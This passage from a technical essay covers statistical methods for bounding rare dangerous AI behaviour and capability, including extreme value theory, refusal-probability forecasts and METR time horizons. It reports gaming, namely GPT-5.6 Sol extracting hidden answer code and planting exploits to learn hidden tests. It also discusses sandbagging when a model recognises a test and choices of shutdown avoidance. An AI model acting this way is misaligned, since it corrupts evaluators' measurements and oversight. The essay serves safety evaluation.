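or about 298 failed tests for every later attempt. At the $10 or so that AISI paid for each long attempt at a hacking task, the tests would cost about $3 million for a single task. A single success among them would raise the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the testers would then need about 472,000 attempts.

A weaker claim about one attacker takes far fewer trials to support. If an amateur can make 30 attempts, and a developer will accept a 10 percent chance that at least one succeeds, about 850 failed trials are enough.

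Testers can easily overlook whether the attempts they count are independent. Suppose that 300 failures come from 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, and that the model can either solve a task nearly every time or never solve it. Repeating a task then adds almost nothing, so the testers have effectively made ten observations. Their upper limit on the share of such tasks that the model can solve is 26 percent, rather than the 1 percent that 300 independent failures would give.

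### The limits of testing for ultra-high reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this arithmetic long before anyone tested language models. Littlewood and Strigini asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) whether anyone could show that complex software met the most demanding reliability targets. They recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they did this work because some systems were required to have a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour.

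If a system runs continuously for T hours without failing, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/T per hour. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours at that confidence level, engineers would have to run the system for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce this to about 340 years.

Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, including models of how reliability grows as engineers remove faults, models of the software's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining these sources could raise the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not enough to meet the target. A program might still meet the target without anyone being able to show it.

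The same obstacle arises for a widely used chat model because it receives so many queries. If it answers a billion queries a day and its developer wants fewer than one dangerous answer a day on average, the probability of a dangerous answer to each query must be below one in a billion. Testers would need 3 billion harmless answers to show this by counting alone.

### Extrapolating from the largest observations

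A count of passes and failures doesn't show how close each failure came to success. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics developed for problems such as estimating flood levels, uses the largest observations to estimate how often even larger ones will occur.

An engineer starts with n measurements, chooses a high threshold u, and keeps only the k measurements above it. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which these exceed the threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if u is high enough. The engineer fits its two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ, to the k excesses. The estimated chance that a new measurement exceeds u + y is then

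P(X > u + y) ≈ (k/n) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−y/σ). Solving for the level that a run exceeds with some small probability q gives

x(q) = u + (σ/ξ) × [(k/(nq))^ξ − 1]

or u + σ ln(k/(nq)) when ξ is zero. The shape ξ matters most. If it is negative, the distribution has a maximum, at u − σ/ξ. If it is zero, the chance of an excess shrinks exponentially with its size. If it is positive, the chance shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the size, and huge values remain possible.

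The loop from the earlier example shows how sensitive the extrapolation is to ξ. Suppose engineers timed it 1,000 times, found that 50 runs took longer than 53 microseconds, and fitted σ = 2.3. The table shows the result for three values of ξ, with σ held fixed.

| Shape ξ | Exceeded once in 1,000 runs (microseconds) | Exceeded once in a million runs (microseconds) | Maximum implied |
|---|---|---|---|
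| −0.2 | 59 | 63 | 64.5 |
| 0 | 62 | 78 | None |
| 0.2 | 67 | 142 | None |

The row for ξ = 0 matches the earlier fitted estimate of 78 microseconds. The three curves are only about 7 microseconds apart at one run in 1,000, where the engineers have data, but 78 microseconds apart at one in a million. With 50 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so the data could not firmly exclude either of the other two values of ξ. The row for ξ = −0.2 implies that no run can take longer than 64.5 microseconds, but the loop's true worst case is 85.

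The extrapolation assumes that the measurements are independent and come from one distribution, which stays the same in later use. The distribution's tail must be smooth enough for the theory to apply. The threshold must be high enough for the approximation to hold, but not so high that too little data remains for fitting. The measurements must also include the kinds of input that produce the largest values, because the fitted curve only extends the pattern in the observed data.

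### The dispute over running times

In 2000, when processors were becoming too complex for static analysis, Burns and Edgar proposed applying extreme value theory to running times. Griffin and Burns later argued in *Realism in Statistical Analysis of Worst Case Execution Times* that running times can violate the theory's conditions in ways that make its estimates unsafe.

A smooth curve fitted to running times can understate the probability of a long run, because programs can stop only at certain moments. Take a program whose running time is always a multiple of five cycles. If it is still running after cycle 6, it will certainly still be running at cycle 9, but the curve gives it some chance of having stopped. Five cycles hardly matter, but a program whose steps take a million cycles each could overrun by a noticeable fraction of a second. Griffin and Burns suggest shifting the data points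 before fitting so that the curve stays above the true probabilities, which makes the estimates too high almost everywhere.

Successive runs are also often dependent. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory, so each run can make the next one faster or slower. In a flight control system, the program's output changes the aircraft's velocity, which is then part of the program's next input. Engineers can weaken this dependence by resetting the system between tests, though some systems can't be fully reset. They can also look for correlations between running times and earlier inputs, but failing to find any doesn't prove independence.

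The requirement of a single distribution is even harder to meet, because each path through a program may have its own distribution of running times. Griffin and Burns point out that if the tests miss the path with the worst distribution, the statistics cannot account for it. They propose either testing every path that a coverage method identifies, or grouping similar runs, analysing each group separately and taking the highest estimate. In Edgar's earlier experiments, the predictions were very accurate for branch prediction, a processor feature whose delays behave much like random noise, but much less accurate for a sorting program, whose work depends on its input.

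Other researchers hoped to avoid the independence problem by replacing the true running times with a deliberately pessimistic distribution, called the probabilistic worst-case execution time (pWCET). Cucu-Grosjean argued in 2013 that engineers who used such distributions could treat runs as independent even when the real runs were not. *What Really is pWCET?* (Bozhko, Marković and colleagues, 2023) showed that the accepted definition of pWCET does not by itself justify treating runs as independent.

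The counterexample uses a program that cycles through four paths taking about 10, 20, 30 and 40 time units, each give or take 2. Nobody knows which path comes first, so a distribution that gives equal weight to 12, 22, 32 and 42 is pessimistic about any single run. Four successive runs use every path once, so they take at least 92 units. A second task needs 110 units within the same 200-unit window and can run only when the program is idle. It is certain to miss its deadline, because the two together need at least 202 units. But if engineers draw four independent values from the pessimistic distribution, the total is 90 or less about a quarter of the time, which would leave enough time for the second task. They would therefore wrongly predict a one-in-four chance of meeting the deadline.

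Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, whose definition this was, had discussed the problem, but in prose outside the definition. Bozhko and colleagues proposed a stricter definition and proved that engineers can safely assume independence when they use the upper bound it gives. They checked the definitions and proofs with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This settles what a probabilistic bound has to satisfy, but engineers still have to show that the distribution they obtained from measurements satisfies it.

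For AI, different kinds of prompt correspond to different paths through a program. Attackers' results are also likely to be dependent, because someone who finds a prompt that works can share it. Multiplying probabilities as if attackers were independent may therefore badly misstate the number of successes.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

A single answer to a query shows only whether the model produced dangerous content that time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a finer measure, the probability that a given query elicits such content. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still elicit it once in a million answers. Researchers can measure this probability for a few hundred queries and use extreme value theory to forecast the highest probability among many thousands.

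Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. They assumed that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative slope a, which corresponds to a tail with ξ = 0. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed, −(log n + b)/a.

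On this model, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the best of 100 queries elicits the behaviour with probability 10^−6 and the best of 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, so the forecast exponent is about −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000. The best of 100,000 queries should therefore elicit the behaviour about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the best of the first 1,000.

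In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries seeking dangerous information about each of ten chemical and nine biological substances. The researchers then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to give one particular sentence containing the information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

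Forecasts made by fitting a line to the highest ten scores missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250, and produced underestimates 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line. The line's forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent that fell within a factor of ten, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Such forecasts are informative, but a developer could not safely set a release threshold close to a forecast value.

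Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The average error in this more realistic setting was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities were also much larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

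The forecasts also cover how often at least one query would succeed if the model answered each query once. This risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to succeed, because many small chances add up. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries for up to 500,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

In a test of misaligned choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a particular use) and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer had an average error of 0.05. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most in practice, where that probability had stayed below one half in every test. All of these experiments drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and none involved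 an attacker who adapted to the model's replies.

### Estimating the probability for a single query

The forecasts need a probability for each query, which takes a lot of computation to measure when the dangerous answer is rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much testing a single answer can miss. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The table compares these samples with a single answer generated by always choosing the most likely next word.

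| Model | Harmful single answer (% of requests) | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 (% of requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

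estimate = (1/k) × the sum over harmful answers of (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

Here k is the total number of answers. If 400 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the original model is a thousandth as likely as the altered model to write each of them, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.0004. The method gives the correct probability on average if the altered model can produce every answer the original can, but a poorly chosen altered model can still make individual estimates very noisy.

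The estimates generally agreed with the 10,000-answer measurements while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answers among the 10,000, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. Even with ten harmful answers in 10,000, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

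Rewording a request greatly changed the results. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in eight million to 28 percent with the most effective paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be far off for another wording of the same request.

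Testing many wordings helps with this. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of the paraphrases to closely predict the worst probability among the rest. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests probably had paraphrases in both groups. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests more than forecasts for new kinds of request.

### Forecasts that miss a rare kind of input

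Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined why forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues go wrong. One source of error is noise in the highest test scores, whose distribution differs between models only in scale. With ten scores, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which is the safe direction. The forecast can also be too high or too low if the true tail curves away from the fitted line.

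The most dangerous error arises when the tests contain no example of a rare, high-risk kind of input. If a share ε of all inputs is of that kind, the chance that M tests miss it but N later uses include it is

(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, ε was 0.32 percent, with 44 test prompts and 891 later ones. If the draws are independent, the formula gives a chance of about 82 percent. Replacing the straight line with a generalised Pareto tail can correct for some curvature, but it cannot provide information about an input the testers never saw.

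Schwarzer and Niekum tested natural prompts using 85,601 user messages labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that each of eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, would begin its reply with an offensive word. Every model's forecast, based on 44 prompts, was too low for at least one number of later prompts. At the number where each model's forecast was worst, the typical true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend by model size.

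These figures come from small tests and, by design, from the least favourable point for each model. In a separate analysis with 5,000 test prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores used. Schwarzer and Niekum think some of these scores have a ceiling, which the fitted line extends past. The direction of the error therefore depends on what testers measure, and they cannot correct for it with a standard margin.

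The proposed remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simple navigation task with rare traps. The first attempts with natural prompts ruined the models' replies, but gentler training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

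Training against a score can also make the score less informative. A model might stop giving away the password at the start of its reply, where the researchers measured leakage, but reveal it later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. It is harder to tell whether the training removed an ability, as an inability argument requires, or only made the model less likely to use it, as with the password-locked models.

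### When a rare success indicates a capability

A rare success is good evidence of capability when an attacker can easily repeat the task and recognise success. If a model writes a working exploit once in 1,000 attempts on average, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts and tries each result has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one that works. The success rate is then a fairly direct measure of what the model can do for that attacker.

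A low rate of harmful answers from a model trained to refuse does not support an inability argument. The models that Jones and colleagues tested probably knew much of the information requested and usually declined to give it. A one-in-a-million probability of a harmful answer would then measure how well the refusal training holds, not whether the model has the knowledge. Anyone able to fine-tune the model could probably raise that probability without teaching it anything new.

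A model can also succeed without the relevant ability. A program that guesses four-digit codes at random will open one lock in 10,000 on average, without using any information about the lock. Testers can account for this by comparing the model's success rate with that of random guessing.

Extreme value theory requires a score that measures how close a failed attempt came to success, which is hard to find for long tasks. A network attack that takes an expert twenty hours may require dozens of correct decisions, and a model that fails it a thousand times may have been one step or twenty steps from success. Hybrid analysis splits the task into milestones, which can provide such a score. Fitting curves across tasks of different lengths instead uses easier tasks to estimate performance on harder ones. The probability of one particular correct solution is a poor score when many solutions would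 work, because it leaves out the others.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect with repeated trials. If a model fails whenever it recognises a test, its failures are systematic, so even its highest scores may not show how well it would perform in real use.

### Uncertainty outside the interval

The confidence limit and the fitted tail both quantify chance variation in tests drawn from a fixed distribution. Suppose testers have recorded the 298,000 failures needed to bound the risk of any success in 1,000 attempts below 1 percent, but one real attempt in 1,000 uses a technique that the tests never included and that always works. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 real attempts would then be about 63 percent, and the test results would be the same as if the technique did not exist.

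Tests can resemble real use overall and still misrepresent its extremes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference, yet have extreme values arbitrarily far apart if the number of uses is large enough. Testers can compare scores from tests and real use where they have data from both, but beyond that range they again depend on assumptions about the tail.

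Testers can at least make the transport assumption, which sets ρ to 1, explicit. If real attempts succeed at most ρ times as often as test attempts, the limit after n failures becomes about 3ρ/n. With ρ = 10, testers need ten times as many failures for the same limit. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a similar adjustment for forecasts. If high scores are at most ρ times as common in use as in testing, a developer expecting N uses can forecast for ρN instead. Testers have to choose ρ using knowledge about users and their methods, because they cannot determine it from the test results alone.

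Weak elicitation can make ρ very large. A million runs of Le and colleagues' hardened model without the password would have given a very narrow interval around a low score, while anyone with the password could have used almost the model's full ability on the first attempt.

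## Capability estimated from many tasks: the time-horizon measurements

Repeated failure at one task does not show how far the task is beyond a model's ability. Testers can learn more from tasks ranging from ones the model nearly always solves to ones it nearly always fails, if they can rank the tasks by difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ranks them by how long they take a skilled person. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's 50 percent time horizon. This length is the person's working time, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

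### From human working time to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. Professionals averaging about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

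The model then attempts each task about eight times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a continuous score, the researchers set a pass mark meant to represent human performance. They assume that the chance of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

which is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. The horizon h is the length at which p is one half, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a task twice as long as the horizon, the chance of success is one third if β is 1 and one fifth if β is 2. A computer finds the h and β that make the observed results most probable, giving each task from a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n so that large families do not dominate. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

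t(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

### Extending the curve to rare successes

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the original suite at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for 50 percent success and 27 minutes for 80 percent. These two figures determine the slope, β. At 80 percent, 1/p − 1 is one quarter and (1/4)^(1/β) = 27/289, so β is about 0.585 and 1/β about 1.71. The formula then gives the horizon at lower success rates.

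| Success rate | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 27 minutes |
| 50 percent | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 10 percent | about 206 hours |
| 1 percent | about 12,500 hours |

The 1 percent horizon is about six years of full-time work. That is more than 400 times the length of the longest task METR tested, so it is no evidence that Opus 4.5 could complete one such project in a hundred. As with a fitted extreme-value tail, the result beyond the data depends on the assumed shape. If the 80 percent horizon were 54 minutes instead of 27, with the 50 percent horizon unchanged, the 1 percent horizon would be about 1,250 hours, a tenth as long.

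The curve also never reaches zero, so it does not rule out success on a task, however long. This is a serious gap for assessing misuse, since a 1 percent success rate can be enough for a persistent attacker. METR does not report horizons at very high success rates either. A 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

The curve can fit badly even within the tested range. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60 percent of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. The suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

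### Variation between attempts and between tasks

METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with different tasks. A computer draws task families at random from the real ones, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the interval, which for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours.

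Results for GPT-5 show why the computer must redraw the tasks as well as the attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated measurements, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It never solved another third, and solved the rest only sometimes. Suppose it solved that last third half the time. The variance of a single attempt, 0.25, then consists of 0.167 between tasks and 0.083 between attempts at the same task, and the standard error of the average success rate is

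√[(0.167 + 0.083 / attempts per task) / number of tasks]

With 30 tasks and six attempts at each, the standard error is 7.8 percentage points. Treating the 180 attempts as independent would give only 3.7. Making 600 attempts at each of the same 30 tasks would reduce the error only to 7.5 points, while testing 300 tasks six times each would reduce it to 2.5.

METR (2026) accordingly enlarged the suite in January from 170 to 228 tasks, and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.5 rose slightly, to 5 hours 20 minutes, but the upper end of its interval fell from 21 hours to about 12. A developer could use this as a conditional upper bound and say that the model's horizon is probably below 12 hours on similar tasks run and scored in the same way. The bound depends on the model failing enough of the long tasks and on the stated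 task lengths being right. METR had times from successful human attempts for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

### Item-response and hierarchical models

Two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, as the results for GPT-5 show. Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing human tests, estimates each task's difficulty from the results. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that model m solves task i is

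p(m, i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_i (θ_m − α_i)))

where θ_m is the model's ability, α_i is the task's difficulty and β_i measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Kwa and colleagues simplified this by setting the difficulty equal to the logarithm of the human time and giving each model, instead of each task, its own slope. They could then fit each model separately and express its ability in hours. In exchange, they had to treat all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

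A hierarchical model can relax that assumption by giving each task an adjustment of its own:

α_i = log t_i + u_i

Here u_i is how much harder task i is for AI models than its length would predict, and the statistician assumes that these values follow a normal distribution around zero. The fit estimates their spread, the models' abilities, and the chance variation between attempts. Ten failures at one unusually hard task then lower the estimate of a model's ability less than ten failures spread over ten tasks. In March, METR (2026) listed separate task difficulties for AI models among the reasonable changes it had not yet made.

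Variation between tasks of the same length matters most when successes are rare. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of success on a typical task of some length, and that its log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) vary across tasks of that length with a standard deviation of 2. Its average success rate on those tasks is then about 4 percent, because a few of them are unusually easy for it. With the same variation, if its chance on a typical task is 88 percent, the average is about 77 percent. Someone who wants to bound the danger should use at least the average, and an attacker who can choose tasks that suit the model may have a higher success rate. Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, adds that if the slope also varies by task, the horizon calculation has to include the uncertainty about that variation too.

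The same tasks tend to be difficult for different models, which also explains why METR trusts its trend more than any single horizon. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon, so the ratios between horizons change less than the horizons themselves. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. But a capability bound depends on the level of the horizon, which an unusually hard set of tasks would still distort.

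Estimating difficulty from results requires many models that have attempted the same tasks, and public data include few. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the seven models with horizons on both versions of METR's suite. A line fitted to the logarithms of the old and new horizons had a slope of 1.206, with an interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. At 1.206, a tenfold gap between two models on the old suite becomes a sixteenfold gap on the new one. The slope is rough because the regression doesn't fully account for errors in the horizons. Costa calculates that detecting a 10 percent departure from 1 would take about 31 models measured on both suites. Costa also cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made item-level estimates and rankings unstable.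 A more elaborate statistical model therefore won't necessarily give a more reliable bound.

### When assumptions outweigh sampling error

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways.

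| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon (hours) | 95 percent interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | none given |

The interval from the standard method excludes both of the other estimates. It covers variation between tasks and attempts under one scoring rule, but not uncertainty about which rule to use. That uncertainty is epistemic, because an attempt in which the model cheats does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Testers could reduce it by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. Counting such attempts as failures is cautious for a lower bound on honest problem-solving, but it can make an upper bound too low, which is the more dangerous error. Someone worried about hacking may also regard the exploits as evidence of capability.

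METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so an inability argument that used it would depend mainly on evidence other than the measured time horizon.

Claude Mythos Preview raised a different problem in May 2026, because its horizon was near the limit of what the suite could measure. METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer and none was longer than 30. The interval's upper end therefore depends on the assumed curve. METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

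Even small choices in how the curve is fitted can change the estimated horizon. Until March 2026, METR's procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length, so removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. The March analysis also found that failures on easy tasks can raise the estimated horizon. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as solved, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without those few failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and fell to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

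Other analyses of the same model's results give a range of answers.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks, METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task length | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The "private tasks" rows leave out the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are public. Opus 4.6's time-horizon estimate falls without them, almost entirely because they include a few machine-learning research tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the fall mostly reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

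The adjustment for task length addresses errors in the human times, since METR's bootstrap doesn't account for them. METR found that about 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded task lengths are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. It warns against relying on the exact results, because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

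Most of the alternative analyses METR tried gave lower 50 percent horizons for recent models, but the estimates stayed within the published intervals, which is mildly reassuring for an upper bound. Many also raised the 80 percent horizon, by up to 100 percent when METR fitted other curves, so they are less reassuring for a developer whose threshold concerns reliable performance.

### What stays outside the interval

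The bootstrap accounts for chance variation between attempts and for the limited number of tasks. A hierarchical model can also include errors in task length, if the statistician specifies their likely size. Neither can account for how the AI would have performed in a set-up that nobody ran. Kwa and colleagues spent limited effort on elicitation and describe their results as a reasonable lower bound. When METR moved its tests to different software in January, GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher on the old software, which METR thinks drew out slightly stronger performance. Larger computation budgets can affect results far more than this change of software did.

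The hours also depend on whose time METR measured. On a handful of real coding jobs from METR's own work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the staff's. A task that takes contractors two hours might therefore take an experienced maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. A threshold stated in hours of expert work needs to specify how familiar the expert is with that work.

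Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's benchmark does. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear feedback. This is a good reason not to treat a horizon as the length of job a company could hand over to a model. It gives less support to an upper bound on what someone could do by misusing a model, because everyday use may not show the model's full capability.

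METR changed the tasks again in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The new suite has much longer tasks, which should help to once again produce the failures needed to set an upper limit on the horizon.

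The models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. A model can complete a week of programming and still fail at research design. An interval for programming therefore cannot bound ability at research design, and a developer who needs a bound on both has to test each separately.

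## Hybrid analysis: measured steps combined by a model of the task

Many dangerous tasks require several abilities in turn, so a developer who has bounded each ability separately still has to work out a bound for the whole task. Engineers of real-time systems have the same problem with long programs. Hybrid analysis combines measurements of short stretches of a program using the program's structure, so it can cover a route that no test followed from start to finish. AI testers can similarly divide a dangerous task into steps, but they have to write the model of the task themselves, whereas engineers can take their model of a program from its code.

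### The costliest path through a program

Engineers divide the program into blocks, which are stretches of code that always run from beginning to end without branching. They time each block during the tests and keep its longest measured time. If block i takes c_i and runs x_i times, then

total time = the sum over all blocks of c_i × x_i

A computer finds the counts x_i that make this sum as large as possible under flow constraints, which are rules that describe the program's structure. The program starts once, leaves each block as often as it enters it, and makes no more than a maximum number of passes through each loop. These constraints let the computer find the path with the largest sum without listing every path, of which a large program may have billions.

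The loop from the earlier example, whose true worst case is 85 microseconds, could have these blocks:

| Block | Longest measured time (microseconds) | True longest time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 5 | 5 |
| Test at the start of each pass | 2 | 2 |
| Short branch | 6 | 6 |
| Long branch | 12 | 13 |
| Exit | 5 | 5 |

The loop makes up to five passes, and each pass runs the test and then one of the two branches. If t, s and l count how often the test, the short branch and the long branch run, the computer has to maximise

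5 + 2t + 6s + 12l + 5, with s + l = t and t ≤ 5

The largest total is 80, when all five passes take the long branch. In the longest run the engineers observed, only two passes took it, and the total was 62. Hybrid analysis has therefore found a path with a higher total than any test, by combining blocks that the tests had covered.

Suppose the long branch takes 13 microseconds when the data it needs are missing from the cache, but the longest time measured in the tests was 12. The calculation counts that branch five times, so the bound of 80 is still 5 microseconds too low. The bound can also be too low if engineers set a loop limit below the true one or never run some block in the tests.

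A hybrid bound can also be too high, because it assumes that every block takes its longest time on every pass and that the program can follow any path the constraints allow. Engineers who know that a path is impossible can add a constraint to exclude it. Bate and colleagues study whether test data can help identify such paths, and whether engineers have enough measurements to trust the result. Relying on too few measurements would be dangerous in the example. If the engineers noticed that the long branch never ran more than twice in testing and added the constraint l ≤ 2, the bound would fall to 62, which is just the high-water mark again.

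Hybrid analysis therefore depends heavily on tests that reach every block. Bate and colleagues used a search to test software from an aircraft engine controller. The search starts from random inputs and changes one at a time, favouring changes that reach new branches, then increasingly those that make loops run longer. They also cite earlier work by Khan, who found that a program's running time depended much more on the path taken through it than on processor features such as caches. That is encouraging for hybrid analysis, which calculates the effect of the path and leaves mostly the smaller effects to measurement.

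For small inputs, engineers can avoid missing a costly case by exploring every path. Frontull, Meitinger and Moser (2026), in *Inferring Empirical Sound Resource Bounds via Symbolic Execution and Linear Programming*, ran programs on symbols that each stand for many possible inputs, and measured cost by counting marked operations instead of microseconds. One of their programs multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. They covered all pairs of lists with up to four elements each, then fitted a formula that no observed cost exceeded. For lists of lengths M and L, the formula gives M + M × L operations, which is exactly right.

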